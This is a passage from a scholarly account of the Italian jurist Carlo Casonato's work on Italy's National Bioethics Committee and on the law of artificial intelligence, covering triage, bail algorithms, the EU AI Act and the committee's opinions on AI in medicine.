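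Tripodina also worries that once the law permits help to die in the name of dignity and equality, all the barriers around it may give way. Casonato's own writing gives her some support, because he uses equality to argue against the life-support condition and then against the requirement that patients perform the last act themselves. Someone could next use the same argument against the requirement of illness. Casonato does not fully answer this worry. He accepts that any limit can always be challenged as unreasonable, but he does not say which limit he would defend.

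### On the National Bioethics Committee

A prime minister's decree created the Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica (CNB) in March 1990. The committee gives the government and parliament non-binding opinions on ethical questions in medicine and the life sciences, and informs the public about these questions.

Casonato joined the National Bioethics Committee on 23 March 2018 for a four-year term, as Chiesa Cattolica reported. The government named the next committee on 6 December 2022 and did not reappoint him. The new members included Raffaele Calabrò, the cardiologist and former senator whose bill Casonato had criticised in 2009.

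The pandemic took up much of his term. Ten of the thirteen opinions from 2020 to 2022 listed in the Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica's *Pareri e risposte* (2026) are about Covid-19. This count excludes two joint opinions with another committee, one of them on artificial intelligence. The list does not include drafters' names, so it is unclear from it which texts Casonato worked on.

The opinion closest to his research was *Riflessioni bioetiche sul suicidio medicalmente assistito*, of 18 July 2019. It came out between the Court's order and its judgment, and the judges cited it on the patchy provision of palliative care. Committee members disagreed, among other things, about what such care can do. Some thought a request to die is often a request to stop suffering, which good care can meet, while others answered that this is not true of every patient.

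In that disagreement, Casonato was very probably among the members open to changing the law, judging by everything else he published on the subject. In the 2022 article he cites the position of "a part" of the CNB in support of his argument about completely paralysed patients, but does not say whether he belonged to it.

### Two kinds of mediation

A year after his term, Casonato wrote about the committee with Luca Savarino, a bioethicist who sat on it with him and stayed on in 2022. Savarino also belongs to the bioethics commission of Italy's Baptist, Methodist and Waldensian churches. In *Il ruolo di mediazione all'interno del Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica*, Casonato and Savarino (2023) distinguish two ways such a body can mediate between a society's moral views.

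Mediation by representation happens when the government picks the members, so that the main views are represented. Mediation by conciliation happens afterwards, when the members try to agree. To help with this, a CNB opinion can report that "some" members think one thing and "others" another, with names, and dissenting members can publish a note alongside the text. Much still depends on the chair, who influences the agenda, the time for discussion and the choice of experts.

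No rule reserves seats for any religion or school of thought. By custom, governments had kept a rough balance between Catholic and secular members and added Jewish and Protestant ones. Casonato and Savarino write that the latest appointments seem to have greatly weakened this custom, but they give no figures. Several of the new members worked at Catholic universities or hospitals, but this is poor evidence of how they will vote.

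In February 2023 the justice ministry asked the new committee about prisoners on hunger strike, and the committee's reply a month later was one of its first. All the members opposed using force on prisoners against their present will. But nineteen held that doctors must still try to save a prisoner who is about to die and can no longer say what they want. Nine said that a refusal made in advance should count for prisoners as it does for anyone else, and two took a position in between. The view of the nine is very close to the one Casonato had defended since 2009.

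The essay also criticises the division into Catholic and secular, which treats all religious ethics as Catholic and hides large differences among secular thinkers. On pandemic questions, the old camps almost completely realigned. This criticism is slightly at odds with regret for the old balance, but the two are consistent if the complaint is that a committee that needed a wider range of opinion got a narrower one.

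### The triage opinion

Casonato and Savarino then use a distinction from the American philosopher Dan Brock to consider how a committee member should behave. Scholars should argue for the truth as they see it, as fully and radically as they can, while members of a public committee should help find a position that as many colleagues as possible can sign without violating their conscience.

The essay's example is the CNB's opinion on intensive care from early April 2020, when hospitals in northern Italy had more patients than they could treat. The committee said openly that doctors had to choose between patients, which the essay calls in some respects historic for Italian bioethics. It said priority should go to the patients most likely to recover, and that age alone should exclude nobody but could weigh heavily in the overall clinical judgment.

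Critics called the opinion too cautious. It did not specify whether doctors with one bed and two patients equally likely to recover could base their choice on years of life saved, which would favour the younger patient.

Casonato and Savarino answer that the committee was also writing for a frightened public. Press campaigns were claiming that hospitals would turn old people away from intensive care, and lockdown measures depended on trust. They say every member's main concern was to avoid damaging that trust, so the committee chose a realistic answer that would also reassure people. Stefano Canestrari, a criminal lawyer who served alongside them, describes the committee's work in general more warmly, calling it an "intellectual adventure" in *L'esperienza di un giurista penalista nel Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica* (2025).

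The answer explains why the committee said nothing about ties, but its silence left doctors to choose between two equal patients without guidance. The silence is also hard to reconcile with Casonato's 2014 argument that expert bodies make the reasons behind a law easier to check, because a committee that leaves out a hard case to keep the public calm makes its own reasons harder to check. Leaving it out may still have been right in the first weeks of April 2020, but the essay offers no test for telling such an emergency from an ordinary controversy in which members would rather not disagree in public.

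## The move to artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2026

Casonato turned to artificial intelligence during his term on the National Bioethics Committee. *Potenzialità e sfide dell'intelligenza artificiale*, which seems to be his first article on the subject, came out in BioLaw Journal on 28 February 2019 and drew conclusions from a conference in Parma. He started from the power of a handful of companies that, by his account, managed the enormous volume of data people produce every day. Constitutional law had put limits on kings, judges and parliaments, and he thought it should now limit these companies too.

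The journal's third issue of 2019 had three papers on the legal, ethical and technical sides of AI. According to BioDiritto's *Profili giuridici, etici e tecnologici dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, they came out of discussions at Fondazione Leonardo, a foundation set up by the aerospace and defence company Leonardo. From the first issue of 2020, the journal and the foundation jointly ran a permanent section on AI. Casonato introduced it that March with the foundation's president, Luciano Violante, a former speaker of Italy's Chamber of Deputies.

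In *Introduzione*, Casonato and Violante (2020) warn that fewer than ten companies lead the AI industry and that national constitutions can hardly restrain them. They do not discuss what interest Leonardo itself might have in the law of AI. The partnership also brought new people to the journal, including Alessandro Pajno, a former president of the Council of State, who joined the steering committee.

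At Trento, the law of AI is also the subject of Casonato's Jean Monnet Chair, known as T4F.

### Why a biolaw scholar writes about AI

Casonato and Violante give two main reasons for the new section. One is that medicine already used AI, for example in robotic surgery and in software that simulates how a drug acts on cells. The other is that the journal had always been about human nature, and that some of the most interesting questions on that subject now came from how people and machines interact.

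Casonato's version of the second reason is that rules for machines are also rules for people, because a society that hands a type of decision to AI gives up making that decision itself. For instance, a hospital that lets software choose who gets the last intensive care bed has also decided that the choice does not need a doctor. For this reason, he and Violante compared AI to a mirror, an image he used again in 2021 and 2025.

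In his first article, Casonato had already offered a test for which decisions people should keep, a question the mirror argument leaves open. A human being should stay involved when a decision matters to the person it affects and calls for discretion. Under this test, software can run traffic lights, but it should not award driving licences by itself, let alone decide on admission to intensive care, the withdrawal of life support, bail or a criminal verdict.

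A lot depends on how much discretion a decision really needs. An examiner could turn the driving test into a fixed checklist, and it isn't clear what a candidate would then lose if a machine marked it.

Informed consent has a smaller role in Casonato's work on AI than in his work on medicine. In 2009 he relied on the patient's refusal as a limit on doctors and parliament. In *Costituzione e intelligenza artificiale* (2019), he argues that consent no longer protects people's data. Users accept the terms of an app without reading them, and this "knowingly uninformed" consent allows companies to profile them. He therefore wants the state to add its own protection, using Article 41 of the constitution, under which private business may not harm safety, liberty or human dignity.

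Casonato opposes compulsory treatment for a patient's own good, but a phone user's situation is different. The user accepts contract after contract from companies that explain very little, whereas a patient discusses one treatment with a doctor who has a duty to explain it.

His concern with equality carries over more directly. Casonato and Violante cite an algorithm in American health insurance that disadvantaged Black patients, and software that sent some Italian teachers to schools far from home although nearer posts were free. The teachers' case reached the Council of State in 2019.

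### Three proposed rights

Casonato proposed three new rights in the same article, published in December 2019:

- a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine
- a right to an explanation of how the machine reached its result
- a right to a decision in which a human being played a significant part

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which takes effect in stages, and Italy's Law 132 of 2025 later covered many of these issues.

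Of the rights Casonato proposed, the right to know whether one is dealing with AI is the one legislation has most fully adopted. He gave a practical reason for it, that a machine can instantly pass on whatever people tell it, and a moral one, that someone who confides in a humanlike robot may later feel betrayed. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This covers a chatbot that talks to a patient, but not software that a doctor consults out of the patient's sight. Article 7 of the Italian law helps fill this gap by giving patients a right to know that AI is in use.

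The right to an explanation that Casonato proposed would cover every public or private decision that affects a person's legal position. Italian judges and public offices already have to give reasons, and he wanted the same from banks, employers and hospitals that use AI. He asked for an account of the machine's logic that an ordinary person could follow, without technical detail. Some experts thought even this was impossible, but he answered that technical difficulty should not stand in the way of such an important right.

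Article 86 of the AI Act grants a narrower version of this right. People can ask for a clear explanation of the part AI played in a decision that seriously affects them, but only for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most diagnostic software is not on that list because the act classes it as high-risk separately, through EU law on medical devices. As a result, a patient with a wrong diagnosis has a less clear right to an explanation under the act than someone who is refused a loan.

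Casonato could build the right to human involvement on the EU's 2016 data protection regulation. Article 22 lets people refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if it has serious effects on them. But it makes an exception when they have given explicit consent, and Casonato thinks this removes much of the right's value, given how people consent online.

The AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but this duty does not give the person affected a right to a human decision. Italy's law comes closer to what Casonato wanted in the two fields he writes about most. Article 15 reserves for judges all decisions on the facts, the evidence and the meaning of the law, and Article 7 leaves medical decisions to doctors.

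### An algorithm in a bail decision

The choice between keeping a defendant in jail and granting bail shows what is at stake. Casonato himself cites some of the best evidence against his position, a study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of more than 758,000 bail decisions in New York between 2008 and 2013. They calculated that an algorithm could have cut crime by almost 25% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, it could have cut the jail rate by more than 40% without any rise in crime. It would also have reduced racial disparities. (Casonato's main text swaps the two percentages, but his footnote has them right.)

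He sets other research against this, including evidence that some risk software used in American courts was biased against Black defendants.

Casonato (2021), in *Giustizia e intelligenza artificiale*, argues that a court decision left to AI would automatically be unconstitutional if nobody could explain how the software reached its result. Article 111 of the Italian constitution requires judges to give reasons, and an unexplained software score would not count as a reason for keeping a defendant in custody. The defence would also struggle to challenge such a score. Casonato asks whether the parties would need a say in choosing the training data, or even in writing the source code. Because the software learns from past cases, it would tend to repeat old decisions after science or social attitudes had changed.

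He accepts that better technology and new procedural rules might solve these problems, but his remaining arguments apply however good the software is. Italian courts give judgment in the name of the people, and he doubts that an algorithm could do so. He also cites the principle of judgment by one's peers, which English barons demanded in Magna Carta in 1215, and argues that no machine can be our peer.

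The appeal to Magna Carta is weak. The barons wanted men of their own rank to judge them, and an Italian career judge is not a defendant's peer in that sense. If "peer" only means "human being", the argument is circular.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on human judgment, took the opposite view. In 2017 he said that AI would make better choices for people because it is free of "noise", the random variation in human decisions. He also thought people often decide irrationally and find reasons afterwards. Casonato replies that software is not neutral either, since people choose its design and data. He adds that machines lack empathy, curiosity and awareness of their own ignorance.

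Kahneman's point about reasons is the more damaging one, because Casonato contrasts opaque machines with judges who explain their decisions. If judges work out their explanations after deciding, the contrast is smaller than he suggests. Some of it remains, because a written judgment gives the losing side something to challenge on appeal, even if it does not record how the judge decided.

Casonato proposes that AI assist and a person decide. He recognizes that the main danger of this arrangement is that a judge may find it safer to follow the software than to take personal responsibility for overruling it. He calls this the "sheep effect", a phrase he takes from the French authors Antoine Garapon and Jean Lassègue.

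The New York study makes the problem harder than Casonato acknowledges. The gains it found come from cases where the algorithm would have decided differently from the judge, so judges who often overrule the software could lose much of that benefit. But if they never overrule it, their review becomes the formality he fears. He doesn't say how a judge should tell when to depart from the score. The AI Act requires companies to help human overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but awareness may not be enough for a judge with many cases.

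### Reading the EU's proposal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Casonato and Marchetti (2021) gave a first assessment of the proposal that September in *Prime osservazioni sulla proposta di regolamento dell'Unione Europea*. Barbara Marchetti, a professor of administrative law at Trento, wrote the parts on risk categories and enforcement, and Casonato wrote most of the part on high-risk systems.

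They wanted rules that would protect rights without disproportionately burdening European research and industry. They also liked the proposal's provisions for change. The Commission could update the list of high-risk uses without the full legislative process, and it would have to review the whole regulation every five years. Companies could test new systems in regulatory "sandboxes", under official supervision, before selling them.

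Casonato had long asked for the same flexibility in biolaw. The article compares the proposal with a Canadian directive on automated decisions that was subject to review every six months. The final AI Act moved towards regular review by requiring the Commission to consider every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changing.

### The 2020 opinion on AI in medicine

In September 2019 the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, asked the National Bioethics Committee for its views on AI in health care. The committee formed a joint group with the national committee for biosafety, biotechnology and life sciences (CNBBSV), and Casonato was one of the group's seven coordinators. Laura Palazzani edited the group's text, so it is hard to tell which passages Casonato wrote. The bioethics committee, including Casonato, approved the text on 29 May 2020 with no votes against, and the biosafety committee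 voted on it a week later.

*Intelligenza artificiale e medicina* (2020), an opinion of the Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica, treats AI as an adviser and leaves the final decision to the doctor. It recommends testing AI products much as researchers test drugs. For example, researchers should compare software for lung disease with a group of lung specialists, and hospitals should use it only if it does better.

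The requirement that software outperform specialists before a hospital may use it is in tension with the rule that doctors always decide, because a doctor who overrules such software will often be wrong. The committee recognized that better performance could lead to doctors being replaced, but it worried more immediately that they would lose their skills by relying on machines. It noted that airline pilots train regularly on simulators to prevent this.

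The committee also warned that companies could design algorithms to favour one class of drugs, or expensive equipment over cheaper alternatives. This is close to Casonato's criticism of the drug industry. Among other things, the committee recommended:

- telling patients about the risks and benefits of AI and the limits on explaining its results
- offering another form of care to patients who do not want AI
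- adding AI experts to the ethics committees that review clinical trials
- updating the law on liability and funding public research

### What the 2026 opinion changed

The Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica returned to the subject on 27 February 2026 with *Relazione di cura, consenso informato e responsabilità nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*. The committee wrote that AI had by then gone from a specialist tool to something everyone used. Casonato had left the committee in 2022 and is not listed among the drafters, the voters or the experts it heard. Silvio Garattini, who had coordinated the 2020 opinion with him, abstained.

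The main change concerns consent. In 2020 the committee said that patients should know what part a machine played in their care. In 2026 it said that patients must give specific consent to the use of AI to support a diagnosis, but that when AI monitors or supplements a treatment, their consent is mainly to the treatment as a whole. In either case the doctor should tell the patient that AI is in use, what it does, and that its results are only probable.

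Hospitals may find this distinction hard to apply, because software that monitors a patient after surgery and warns of an infection is also diagnosing.

The committee also asked for less explanation than Casonato had. It pointed out that nobody can break every complex decision into simple steps, whether a person or a machine makes it. Doctors need to know how reliable a system is, where its limits are and what clinical reasons support its advice. This standard is probably more workable for hospitals. However, it would not satisfy Casonato's 2019 proposal if the doctor knew the software was usually right but could not say why it had reached a particular result.

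The opinion also addresses problems that had grown since 2020, including patients' use of generative AI to diagnose themselves without a doctor. The committee supported having public institutions supervise the use of health data, in addition to individual consent, because patients cannot follow everything that happens to their records. In 2019, Casonato had made a similar argument about online data. The committee also wanted developers, manufacturers and hospitals to share liability with doctors, since the AI Act does not settle who pays when AI contributes to a medical error.

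Maurizio Mori, a bioethicist on the committee, voted for the opinion but attached a long note of disagreement. He thought AI was a revolution whose course nobody could control, and that his colleagues were treating it as just an improved tool. He objected most strongly to a sentence that made it a priority to protect the doctor's professional autonomy and the care relationship. In his view, this reverses Law 219/2017, which bases that relationship on the patient's consent.

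Mori's emphasis on consent is close to Casonato's earlier argument about refusing treatment. But Mori goes too far when he says the law bases the doctor-patient relationship on consent "and nothing else". Under the same sentence of the statute, the patient's autonomy and the doctor's professional autonomy meet in the act of consent.

Mori also suggested that AI could help establish what patients who can no longer speak would have wanted. Such a tool would suit the "biographical" approach that Casonato defended in the Englaro debate. But Casonato lists the withdrawal of life support among the decisions that need a human being. The two positions are compatible if the software only provides evidence, although the family and doctors, like a judge, might then find its answer hard to overrule.

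### Casonato's position in 2025

Casonato had restated his view a year earlier, in the essay for the journal's tenth anniversary. In it he defends the decision to give AI its own section, which he says confirmed the journal's original focus on the person. He calls AI less a technical question than a social and human one. He argues that before people decide which tasks to hand over to AI, they must decide what kind of society and human being they want for themselves and later generations.

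He presents this as a choice between putting the person back at the centre and permanently replacing the person with better-performing systems. His proposals are less stark, and most concern doctors and judges who use AI and remain responsible for their decisions.
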